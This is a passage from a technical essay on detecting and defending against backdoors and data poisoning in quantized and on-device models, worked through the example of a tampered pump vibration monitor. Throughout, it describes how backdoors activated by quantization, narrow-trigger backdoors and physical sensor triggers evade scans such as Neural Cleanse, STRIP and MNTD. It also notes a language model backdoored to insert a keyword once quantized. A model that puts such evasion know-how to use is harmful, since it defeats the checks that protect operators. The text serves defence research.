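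A nearly unchanged model should not allow a patch of size 27.9 for every class when the smallest reported patch at full precision was 215.6. Missing gradients could explain this. According to the same PyTorch documentation, "only the forward pass is supported for quantized operators", so the software can compute the model's answers but not how a change in the image would affect them. The forum user yyl-github-1896 tried to compute such gradients and got an error (*Can we calculate gradients for quantized models?*). One converted layer at the end is enough to cause this failure, because every gradient has to pass through it on the way back to the image.

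Neural Cleanse minimises a sum of two parts:

(error in reaching class k) + λ × (patch size)

The first part depends on the model and the class, and the second only on the patch. If the first part has no gradient, the search can still follow the gradient of the second, so the program would run without an error message. It would shrink the patch by the same amount for every class, producing ten identical sizes. The 4-bit models did not have this problem because Pandey and Ye rounded the weights and then did all calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps gradients available.

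This explanation fits all the reported numbers but is an inference from the documentation. To test it, someone could store the same rounded 8-bit weights as 32-bit numbers and run the scan again. If the patch sizes then differed and class 0 stood out, the earlier scan would have failed because the software gave it no gradients, not because quantization hid the backdoor.

### Evidence that scans can work after conversion

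Ma and colleagues had already found backdoors in 8-bit models with Neural Cleanse. It flagged four models after conversion, including ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the same combinations that Pandey and Ye used, with anomaly indices of 3.11 and 3.25. (The text of Ma and colleagues' paper also counts four flagged models but names a partly different set.) Ma and colleagues' backdoors were the kind that conversion activates, and their trigger, a white square of 6 by 6 pixels, was larger than Pandey and Ye's.

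STRIP also worked after conversion. It needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so it avoids the software problem. Two other scans, ABS and MNTD, failed on the converted models. MNTD is trained to recognise backdoors from a model's raw output scores, and conversion had changed these from continuous values to integers between −128 and 127.

Some scans can therefore lose their signal after conversion in some software, but this isn't a general property of 8-bit models. The practical obstacles to such a scan are more convincing. A TensorFlow Lite file doesn't support computing gradients, so an engineer has to extract the weights, match them to the network's design and write an emulator of the device's arithmetic. Ma and colleagues did this partly because running the converted model on an ordinary computer took about 6 seconds per image. At that speed, a scan with 1,000 search steps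 for each of ten classes would take almost 17 hours, even with one image per step.

Each conversion format may need its own emulator, and each converted model may need its own scan. For these reasons, Ma and colleagues expect most users to scan only the full-precision model, although the researchers recommend examining the quantized one. Pandey and Ye advise running defences before quantization. Each recommendation suits the attack that its authors studied, so a factory that doesn't know which attack to expect would have to scan both before and after quantization.

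Neural Cleanse also can't flag a model with only two classes, such as "healthy" and "damaged", which matters for small monitors. If the patch sizes are 20 and 200, the median is 110 and both sizes are 90 away from it, so the MAD is 90 and both indices are exactly 1. The same happens with any two different sizes, so the index never reaches 2, however small the backdoor's patch is.

### What a check costs at run time

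A test on the device can examine each input as it arrives, when the trigger is actually present. In the version that Pandey and Ye used, STRIP runs the model on 100 blended copies of every input. If one inference takes 20 ms, the extra inferences take

100 × 20 ms = 2,000 ms

or two seconds per decision. The vibration board of Sunaga and colleagues scores a new window every second, so a similar device would fall further behind with each one. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds. The check would also use about 100 times as much energy for inference, which would quickly drain a small battery.

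Some versions of the test need less computation. Ma and colleagues give the example of STRIP with 20 copies, which would take 0.4 seconds and fit within the pump monitor's one-second cycle. The monitor also doesn't need to test every window, because a bearing wears out over days or weeks and the contractor has to keep the hum going all that time. Testing one window in a thousand would give 86 tests a day and add an average of 2 ms per window. For slow processes like this, the premise about computing time is weak.

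It is less clear that STRIP would recognise the hum. The test treats an unchanging answer as suspicious, but blending one healthy window with other healthy ones should also give "healthy" every time. Someone would have to adapt the test to vibration data, for example by blending windows with recordings of known faults.

Other checks need far less computation because they measure the chip's power consumption instead of running the model again. *AdvScan* (2026) adds about 2.6 ms per inference on two microcontrollers. It detects evasion attacks, so its results don't show that it would detect a backdoor's trigger.

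*Michscan* (2025), which is closer to the problem, compares power measurements statistically to determine whether the model on a device is still the intended one. The paper reports tests on a microcontroller with four small models and three kinds of attack, including backdoors and poisoning. Such a check needs a reference for the intended model. If the factory recorded that reference after training on the contractor's data, the poisoned monitor would presumably match it.

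It is hard to judge whether defences developed on large computers would suit small devices. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a method that corrects a backdoored model's answers in about 12 to 15 ms per image on an A100, a data-centre processor, compared with about 1,400 ms for an earlier method. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 5% reported execution time. In their own tests, three defences did not finish within 10 hours. Huckelberry and colleagues list the feasibility of backdoor defences on TinyML devices as an open question. It is therefore uncertain whether a microcontroller can run a useful check, and even if none can now, methods that need less computation may change that.

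### Checks that miss the same attacks

Even imperfect checks might seem safe in combination. Suppose four checks each miss 30% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that pass all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

or 0.81%. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 8 get through. But if all four checks miss the same attacks, 300 get through, and the last three checks add nothing.

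The combined miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the rate at which each later check misses the attacks that got past all the earlier ones. If the first check misses 30% and each later check misses 80% of what reaches it, the combined rate is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 15%. It can also be lower than 0.81% if each check is good at catching what the others miss. The four individual miss rates therefore don't determine the combined rate.

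Several results suggest that misses do overlap. Ma and colleagues built a variant of their backdoor in which the trigger works only on images from certain classes. They tested it on one network, before and after conversion:

| Check | Sign of a backdoor | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (clean model: 93.44%) | Large drop | 93.56% | 93.26% |
| Neural Cleanse | Above 2 | 1.73 | 0.96 |
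| ABS | Above 88% | 50.36% | 53.69% |
| MNTD | Near 100% (50% is guessing) | 51.95% | 53.08% |

The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time after conversion, but the model passed every check in the table at both points. Ma and colleagues report that this kind of backdoor also evades STRIP. Neural Cleanse, ABS and STRIP all assume that the trigger works on any input, so an attack whose trigger works only on some inputs can get past all three.

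An attack on the pump could easily be of this kind. The contractor wants the hum to hide worn bearings and has no reason to hide cracked rings or a failing motor. If the training recordings combine the hum only with worn bearings, the monitor might learn to ignore only worn bearings when the hum is present, though it might also learn to ignore other faults.

Abad and colleagues found similar overlap among scans of finished models. Neural Cleanse and two newer scans detected successful attacks that used wrong labels and a simple patch, but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, a method that leaves the labels correct. The researchers also note that attacks leave traces in different places. WaNet, which warps images slightly, is hard to see in the images but stands out in the network's internal values. Another attack, Grond, is inconspicuous in the images, the internal values and the weights.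 A check of the internal values could therefore catch WaNet where a check of the images missed it, but checks in all three places could miss Grond.

Averages like 0.81% also apply only if the attacker doesn't choose the attack with the checks in mind. An attacker who knows the four checks and can test against copies of them will look for one of the 8 in 1,000 attacks that pass them all. Once the attacker finds one, the checks give no protection against that attacker. Only about 58% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed covered attackers who adapt to the defence.

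Adding more checks also increases false alarms. If each of four checks wrongly flags 5% of sound models and their errors are independent, 18.5% of sound models (1 − 0.95⁴) will fail at least one check. Engineers may respond by loosening the thresholds, which raises each check's miss rate.

### How much of the argument one attack can satisfy

The narrow-trigger backdoor of Ma and colleagues comes closest to supporting the whole argument. The model stayed accurate on clean inputs, and the backdoor was inactive before conversion and evaded three scans after conversion and a run-time test. But the attackers controlled the training, so they did not have to get poisoned data past a screen. The table also covers only one network.

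If an attacker can only tamper with a sensor, the attack chain fails at an earlier stage. Poisoned recordings produce an ordinary backdoor that is active at full precision, and at that precision Neural Cleanse found both of the backdoors that Pandey and Ye planted. The backdoors appeared to escape the scan after conversion, but this may be because gradients were missing. None of these studies put a model trained on physically tampered sensor data through all five checks.

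A sensor attacker might still escape detection. The scans that worked looked for white squares in images, and a monitor that learns only from healthy vibration has no classes for Neural Cleanse to compare. Passing five separate checks is weak evidence of safety, but this argument doesn't establish how often a compromised monitor would pass them.

Research on defences does little to answer that question, because it mostly examines one stage at a time. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the 183 defences work on the finished model and 33% work during training. Fewer than 1% consider all stages of training.

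### When separate checks are enough

Separate checks are enough when each one guarantees what the next one assumes. For the pump monitor, the chain could look like this:

| Stage | What the check assumes | What the check guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Nothing about the data | Every "healthy" recording comes from a sound bearing and an untampered sensor |
| Training | The recordings are sound | For every input in a stated range, the score is on the correct side of the alarm threshold by at least a margin m |
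| Conversion | The margin is at least m | No score in that range changes by as much as m |
| Inference | The converted model is correct within the range | Any input outside the range raises an alarm |

If all four guarantees hold, the monitor classifies every input in the range correctly and reports any input outside it. Nobody has to test the system as a whole, because the guarantees together cover every possible fault.

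The usual checks don't establish everything the next stage relies on. An accuracy test shows that the model is right on most of the test windows, but the next engineer assumes it is right in general. The next stage relies on every answer the converted model gives, but the conversion check shows only that average accuracy has stayed the same.

The guarantee for conversion has to cover the worst case. In the earlier example of a unit with 100 inputs, rounding to 8 bits could shift the sum by at most about 0.3, even if an attacker coordinated all the errors. If the unit's sum always stays at least 0.5 away from its threshold, conversion can't change its decision, whether or not anyone has tampered with the weights.

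For a large network, such limits tend to become too loose to be useful, because the possible errors build up from layer to layer. A sound model might then fail the check because nobody can prove that it is sound. Tight limits are easier to prove for simple monitors. If conversion changes each of the 32 similarity values in Ferraz's detector by at most 0.001 and leaves the threshold unchanged, the score changes by at most 0.032. An engineer can compare that figure with the required margin.

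Guarantees about a fixed model no longer apply once the device starts to learn. Each update requires new guarantees for data collection and training, usually with no engineer present. An automatic check can also become part of the attack. For example, Ino and colleagues used the fan detector's drift detection to make the detector learn a false normal state.

The guarantee for collection is the hardest to obtain because it concerns the bearing and the sensor, and testing the recordings alone can't provide it. The factory would need somebody other than the contractor who supplied the bearing to inspect it before and after the weeks of recording, and to make sure nobody had access to the sensor in between.

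## Defences that cover more than one stage

A compromised pump monitor can pass five checks because each check examines one stage and relies on the others being sound. Several defences link stages, but each depends on an assumption that some attackers can violate.

| Defence | Links it covers | What it assumes | Cost on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Collection to training, and on to the installed model | The reading was true before the device signed it | A secret key and some radio traffic |
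| Sensors that check one another | Physical event to recording | The attacker can't fool all the sensors consistently | Extra sensors, or a little arithmetic |
| Paired testing | Trained model to deployed model | The test inputs exercise the fault | None, unless it continues during use |
| Weight correction | Trained model to converted model | The backdoor is inactive before conversion | None |
| Distillation on clean data | Trained model to its successor | The recordings are clean and lack the trigger | None |
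| Approval and rollback | One update to the next | Trusted recordings or a well-informed engineer | Memory for recordings and old versions |
| Certificates | Collection to training, sometimes also to use | A limit on what the attacker can alter | Often dozens of models |

### Signed records

A digital signature lets anyone verify that a file comes from the holder of a secret key and hasn't changed since the holder signed it. Dahme, who relabelled recordings so that a model mistook trucks for cars, proposes that each pipeline stage sign its output and that the next stage verify the signature before using the output.

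Dahme arranges recordings in a Merkle tree to avoid signing thousands of them one by one. Software computes a hash for each recording from its identifier, label, sound file and spectrogram. It then hashes these hashes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing one label changes the root, so a training program can compare the root with the signed one and exit before training if they differ. Proving that a recording belongs to a set of 9,600 requires only 14 other hashes, or 448 bytes.

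A signature can't reveal that a sensor reported a false value, because the error occurs before the value is signed. Suppose the pump's vibration is 2.0 and the contractor's loudspeaker makes the accelerometer report 2.7. The microcontroller hashes and signs 2.7. When the factory checks the record, the hash matches, the signature is valid and the key belongs to the right device. The check proves only that the record still contains what the microcontroller received, so it would fail if somebody later corrected the value to 2.0.

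Wrong labels can get through in the same way. Dahme lists signed files as a control that catches both label changes and backdoors, but the attackers in the paper include a compromised annotation company. If that company delivers wrong labels, the first signed version already contains them. Dahme shows that the program stops when someone has altered the label list, but gives no measurements of time, memory or energy.

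The burden of signing on a small device depends on how often it signs. Dahme chose ML-DSA-65, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Each signature takes up about 3.3 kB, 165 times the size of the 20-byte result that Sunaga and colleagues' board sends. A monitor could instead sign the root of a hash tree once a day. If it hashes a window every second and builds the tree as it goes, it needs to keep only about 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, in memory.

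Signatures also help after somebody discovers an attack. If each model carries a signed list of the recordings it learned from, an engineer who finds the loudspeaker can identify every model trained on the tampered recordings and retrain it without them. The engineer can also repeat the conversion with trusted software and the recorded settings. If the conversion is repeatable and the result differs from the installed file, somebody may have tampered with the conversion software, as in the QURA attack.

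A signed archive can also preserve a clean version of the data for comparison. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove that a statistical test can detect an effective trigger attack with better odds than guessing, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The proof covers classification but not regression or time series, and it requires a data source that was clean at some point. If the contractor installs the worn bearing before the first recording, no clean version exists. Esfandiari and colleagues also warn that signing models is probably not enough, because a model that learns from a poisoned model's answers can become poisoned too.

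### Sensors that check one another

Extra sensors can expose a false reading before the device signs it. With three accelerometers on the pump, the monitor could use the middle reading. If the true vibration is 2.0 and a disturbance raises one reading to 2.7, the middle reading stays at 2.0. But if a loudspeaker raises all three to 2.7, the readings match and the middle one is wrong. Three accelerometers of the same model in the same box are likely to respond to the same sound, so sensors of different types offer better protection.

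Lee (2025), in *Gyro-Mag*, estimates one sensor's reading from another that works on a different principle. Drones and phones contain a gyroscope, which measures how fast the device rotates, and a magnetometer, which measures the direction of the Earth's magnetic field relative to the device. When the device turns, the field's direction appears to turn the other way, so the magnetometer also provides information about rotation. For one axis, the estimated speed is

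ω = rate of change of arctan(M₁ / M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the field strengths along the other two axes. If this angle changes by 2 degrees in 0.02 seconds, the device is turning at 100 degrees per second, or 1.75 radians per second. A gyroscope reading of 1.8 fits this estimate, but a reading of 2.5 is 0.75 too high. When the average difference exceeds 0.25, the software assumes an attack and uses the estimate instead of the gyroscope.

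Lee played ultrasound at ten sensor models from 5 cm away, and none of their magnetometers responded. An attacker who disturbs the gyroscope with sound would therefore need a second method to keep the gyroscope and magnetometer readings consistent. In simulated drone flights, an attack reduced the average correlation between the actual and intended paths to 0.06, and the defence raised it to 0.91.

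The paper's main figure, 99.78% resilience, is weaker evidence because it comes from sensors that nobody attacked. It is the share of 55,661 recordings of people walking, exercising and doing chores in which the path calculated from estimated rotation closely matched the path calculated from measured rotation. This shows that the estimate is a good substitute for a gyroscope, but not how often the system would notice an attack. The false-alarm rate on the same data was 0.052%.

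Each estimate took about 3 microseconds in Matlab. Lee concludes from this that low-power chips could run the method, but did not time it on one. Even on a chip a thousand times slower, an estimate would take only about 3 ms.

The method relates the two sensors through geometry rather than training data, so an attacker can't poison that relation as they could the learned relations at the water plant. It can't check rotation around the direction of the magnetic field, because that rotation doesn't change the magnetometer reading. Lee excludes attacks on the magnetometer because they work only from within about 5 cm. That is reasonable for a flying drone, but someone with access to the pump could tape a magnet to the box.

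The pump would also need a different relation, because neither sensor measures vibration. An engineer might estimate the vibration from the motor's current, but early bearing damage could change the vibration and hardly affect the current. A mismatch could therefore mean either an attack or the fault the monitor is supposed to find.

### Active challenges

A device can also test its sensor by producing a known signal. The pump monitor could contain a small vibration motor that pulses at random moments. If the contractor has replaced the accelerometer's output with invented readings, the pulses will be missing from them. An attacker with a 50% chance of guessing whether a pulse will occur has about a 0.1% chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row.

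This challenge doesn't expose the loudspeaker, because the accelerometer still works and measures the pulse on top of the false vibration. Sensors that emit their own signal allow a better test. A lidar can stop firing its laser at random moments, and any return it measures during the pause must come from another source.

If the attacker disturbs all the sensors at once, both comparisons and challenges can fail. Three accelerometers exposed to the same sound could give matching readings and still detect every pulse. A staged scene, such as one with a worn bearing, gets past both defences because the bearing affects every untampered sensor and doesn't interfere with the pulse. To issue challenges, a small monitor also needs a moving part and the energy to run it. None of the experiments described so far tested active challenges on a device that learns.

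### Paired testing

In paired testing, an engineer runs the same inputs through the full-precision model and the deployed one, then investigates the inputs on which they differ. This can reveal changes that don't show up in average accuracy. Suppose both versions of the pump monitor judge 960 of 1,000 windows correctly, but the deployed one misses a cracked ring in 14 windows where the full-precision one caught it, and correctly judges 14 healthy windows that the full-precision one got wrong. The paired test would show 28 disagreements. Ordinary rounding also causes some disagreements, so the engineer should look for a pattern, such as 14 misses of the same fault.

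The method works only if the test inputs trigger the fault. If a fault affects 3% of windows, the chance that 100 random windows include at least one affected window is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the fault appears only with a 180 Hz hum and no test window contains the hum, the test cannot find it. An attacker who builds a quantization-conditioned backdoor trains the full-precision and quantized versions of the model to agree on ordinary inputs.

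Faults that need no trigger are easier to find. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* describes a language model that inserted the attacker's keyword into 0.07% of its answers at full precision and 92.9% at 8 bits. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was nearly the same at both precisions (39.0 and 39.3), but running a few ordinary prompts through both versions would have exposed the attack.

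Paired testing also misses any fault present in both versions. The backdoor that Pandey and Ye planted in a traffic-sign model worked equally well before and after conversion to 8 bits, so the two versions would agree almost every time even if every test image contained the trigger. Finding such a fault requires a model trained on other recordings, such as those from pumps the contractor never touched. Comparing the monitor with that model would also cover the collection and training stages, but differences between pumps would cause some disagreements too.

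Testing 1,000 windows on the device takes 20 seconds at 20 ms per inference. The factory could also keep testing during use by sending some raw windows to a server that runs the full-precision model. A window of 1,024 two-byte readings takes 2 kB, so sending one in a thousand adds about 180 kB per day. Some of the windows sent would contain the hum, since the contractor has to keep it going for weeks. If the backdoor became active only through conversion, the server's model would report damage and the device would not.

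### Removing a backdoor with weight arithmetic

An engineer can try to remove a quantization-conditioned backdoor without finding it first. *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, from June 2026, presents a method called QVec. It quantizes the model once, measures how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weights part of that distance in the opposite direction:

δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − αδ

Here W stands for the original weights, Q for quantization and α for the size of the correction. The engineer then quantizes W′ and installs the result.

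In the earlier example, rounding turned weights of 0.24 and −0.26 into 0.2 and −0.3, which pushed their sum below −0.05 and made the unit fire. Rounding lowered both weights by 0.04, so a correction with α = 0.3 raises each original weight by 0.012, to 0.252 and −0.248. These round to 0.3 and −0.2. Their sum is 0.1, so the unit stays inactive.

If the step stays the same, the correction only changes the rounded values of weights that were close to a rounding boundary. At α = 0.3, a weight rounds the other way if its original error was more than 77% of the maximum. If the errors are evenly distributed, that is about 23% of the weights. The clipping attack probably leaves many weights near a boundary, because it stops them there when clean training would push them across.

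The direction of the correction matters. In one test, QVec worked best with α between 0.2 and 0.4. When the researchers shuffled the values of δ within each layer, the best α was about 0.8, and the correction removed the backdoor less effectively.

The table gives attack success rates for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. EFRAP is the earlier method that rounds selected weights away from the nearest value. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. QVec could lower the model's accuracy by at most 2% of its previous value.

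| Dataset and precision | Attack | No defence | EFRAP | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | Clipping | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | Hong and colleagues | 96.7% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | Clipping | 97.3% | 5.4% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | Hong and colleagues | 97.9% | 1.5% | 14.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8 bits | Clipping | 98.0% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8 bits | Hong and colleagues | 97.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
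| Tiny-ImageNet, 4 bits | Clipping | 98.2% | 38.6% | 1.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4 bits | Hong and colleagues | 90.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

QVec greatly weakened every attack in the table, but EFRAP did better in three of the four CIFAR-10 tests. Against the clipping attack on a ResNet-18 with Tiny-ImageNet at 4 bits, no correction met the 2% limit, so QVec left the model unchanged and the attack still succeeded 96.6% of the time. On the language model, QVec reduced the keyword rate in the 4-bit NF4 format from 89.3% to 0.07%, but the MMLU score fell from 38.9 to 31.9.

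These results may be better than a factory could achieve. The published procedure tests several values of α and, among those that preserve accuracy, selects the one with the lowest attack success rate. Measuring that rate requires the trigger, which the defender in the paper's threat model doesn't have. That defender would have to choose α by accuracy alone and might choose a worse value.

The researchers also tested QVec against an attacker who knows about it and adds very large weights to interfere with it. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, QVec still cut the attack success rate from 91.9% to 8.0%. The attack had also reduced the model's accuracy to 61.2%, which would probably arouse suspicion.

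QVec adds no work on the device because the corrected model has the same size and format. It covers only backdoors that conversion activates, so it does not address an ordinary backdoor from the contractor's recordings. The researchers also exclude malicious conversion software such as QURA.

### Distillation on clean data

In the experiments described earlier, distillation on clean data removed some but not all backdoors with artificial triggers. Distillation runs on a server, and a factory may want a smaller student model anyway. It requires recordings that the contractor couldn't influence.

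Distillation should also remove a backdoor that only quantization activates, if the student learns from the full-precision teacher. That teacher answers normally even when the trigger is present, so its answers contain little trace of the backdoor. The student also has new weights, which lack the coordinated rounding errors. This is an inference from how the attack works, not an experimental result. If the teacher were quantized before distillation, its backdoor would already be active.

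### Approving and undoing updates

A device that learns in use can test each update before relying on it. The pump monitor could store ten recordings of healthy bearings and ten of damaged ones, all made by a trusted engineer before installation. After each update, it would score all twenty and return to the old version if the new one accepted a damaged bearing as healthy. With 256 one-byte values per recording, the set takes up about 5 kB, and scoring it at 20 ms per recording takes 0.4 seconds.

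Such a test might have stopped the attack on the fan detector if the stored set had included an unbalanced fan. But it wouldn't stop an attacker who imitates a fault missing from the set. The recordings must also resemble the machine the device runs on. TinyOL's developers found that moving a board slightly can change its readings enough to matter.

A person could approve some updates instead. The fan detector trains a new sub-model only when it detects a change, so an engineer could review the change before training starts. An engineer who knows the fan has only one speed would reject a second normal state. But an engineer can also approve a bad update, as when someone presses the "train" button on a pump with a worn bearing. With gradual updates, there is also no obvious point at which to seek approval.

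Rollback restores an earlier version of the model after somebody discovers the tampering. A saved copy of the fan detector's 8,000 learned numbers takes up 32 kB at 32 bits each, about an eighth of a Raspberry Pi Pico's memory. The detector's sub-models learn separately, so an engineer could also delete the poisoned one and keep the others. Rolling back a single model that learns continuously also discards everything legitimate it has learned since the earlier version was saved.

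Rollback works only if the device has kept a model version from before the attack. If it stores four weekly versions and the contractor began loosening the mounting ten weeks ago, all four were trained on tampered recordings. The factory must also remove the tampered recordings from its archive, or the next retraining will bring the fault back. The closest measured evidence comes from Hu and Duan's test for poisoned updates, which needs far more memory than a microcontroller has.

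### Certificates against poisoned records

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. Many certificates build on *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which divides the training records into groups, trains a model on each group and takes a majority vote. A hash of each record determines its group, so adding or deleting a record affects only one model.

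Suppose 51 models examine a window, and 40 vote "damaged" and 11 "healthy". If an attacker's records change 14 votes, "damaged" still wins by 26 to 25. A fifteenth changed vote could reverse the result, so the certificate covers 14 added or deleted records. Altering one record can count as two changes, because its new content may move it to a different group.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* reports that, for at least half of the test images in a set of handwritten digits, the model's prediction is certified to withstand the addition or deletion of more than 500 training images. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the method also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

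Someone who controls a sensor can easily exceed such limits, since one of twenty pumps may supply 5% of the records. The factory could instead give each pump's recordings their own group. The same proof would then apply to compromised sensors rather than records, and the outcome of a 15 to 5 vote would stay the same even if four sensors were compromised. However, each model would learn from only one pump and might be much less accurate.

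The certificate can also cover conversion. The proof requires only that no model depend on another group's records, so an engineer can quantize the models separately and let the quantized versions vote. The proof would fail if the engineer used untrustworthy shared recordings to set the quantization ranges, or if the conversion software were malicious.

Running all the models takes a lot of computing resources. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that certificates of this type add little overhead to training but substantial overhead in use. Twenty networks of 60 kB each need 1.2 MB, more than four times the memory of a Raspberry Pi Pico.

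In principle, distillation could move this work to a server. If the vote on every recording in a trusted distillation set has a certificate, the student receives the same labels whether or not the attack took place. With the same starting weights and training order, training then produces the same student. The student must be trained on the final votes, not on probabilities, and the argument fails if even one recording lacks a certificate. This guarantee follows from the proof but would probably be hard to achieve with real data.

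### Certificates that also cover altered inputs

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the measurements, instead of the records, among several models that vote, so a compromised measurement affects at most one vote. In their example of a sensor network, an attacker who controls one sensor can alter its value in every record, both in training and in use. A measurement altered at both times counts only once in the certificate.

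Suppose the pump has sensors for vibration, sound, temperature, pressure and motor current, with one model for each. If all five models would otherwise vote "damaged", two compromised sensors cannot change the majority vote. The contractor's hum could therefore reach both the accelerometer and the microphone, in training and later as a trigger, without changing the result.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on weather data with 128 measurements per record. At least half of the temperature predictions were within 3°C and were certified against arbitrary changes to four measurements. With settings that protected against only one changed measurement, 85.3% of predictions were within 3°C, compared with 76.1% for the stronger protection. Checking a prediction with 21 models took about 0.1 ms on a desktop computer.

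This protection limits what the models can learn. If one model receives only the water level and another only the flow, neither can detect a contradiction between the two, and detecting such contradictions is the main protection at the water plant. The main certificate also assumes correct labels. A worn bearing recorded as healthy violates that assumption and affects several sensors at once.

Other certificates show that no small change to an input can alter the model's answer. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that these don't cover physical triggers or triggers that are meaningful features of the scene. A real hum may change the spectrum by more than the certificate allows.

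### Certificates for the training process

Some certificates need only one deployed model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight that contains every value the permitted poisoning could produce. If all the values in a range round to the same number, the permitted poisoning cannot change the quantized weight. With a quantization step of 0.1, for instance, every weight between 0.18 and 0.22 rounds to 0.2.

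The ranges can grow too wide to be useful. Suppose each batch contains ten records, one of them poisoned, and the training software limits each record's gradient to between −1 and 1. The poisoned record can change the average gradient by up to 0.2, which moves the weight by up to 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.1. Adding up these direct effects over 100 updates extends the range by 2 in either direction, so the range for a weight near 0.2 would run from about −1.8 to 2.2.

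Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by putting the data changes, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. They tested linear models on datasets of 80 to 320 training records. On an artificial set of 100 points, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour for at most five changed labels. With more, it gave a valid but looser limit. Earlier range-based methods guaranteed no correct predictions on these datasets. The researchers describe how to include altered inputs, but did not test this.

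The certificates also assume a fixed dataset, starting point and order of training, so they don't cover a device that keeps learning. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches each update and adapts. They work out limits for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

Suppose the pump's healthy vibration is 2.0, each reading has a 5% chance of being poisoned, and no poisoned reading can exceed 2.6. In the long run, the attacker can raise the expected running average to at most 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 2.6 = 2.03. But if the contractor rattles the housing for an hour, every reading in that hour is poisoned, which breaks the assumption of a fixed 5% chance. The certificates of Bose and colleagues also limit only the average harm over a long time, so they don't rule out a missed alarm on the day the bearing cracks.

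### Official guidance

In 2025, the NSA and its partners recommended hashes, signatures and monitoring. Of these, signatures can link stages if they stay with the data as it moves from one stage to the next. None of these measures compares the deployed model with the trained one, or tests whether a fault on the machine leads to an alarm.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The principles call for continuous testing of models, oversight and plans for responding to incidents. They are advice, so they don't legally require an end-to-end check. A factory could satisfy a general call for testing by measuring accuracy on stored recordings, and a backdoored monitor could pass that test.

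A more demanding test would fit a bearing with known damage to the pump and check whether the installed monitor raises an alarm. Somebody other than the contractor would have to choose the bearing. This test covers every stage from the sensor to the alarm and needs no extra memory on the device, but it interrupts production and covers only the faults that the factory tries. It will also miss a backdoor that depends on the hum of the contractor's motor if that motor is off during the test.
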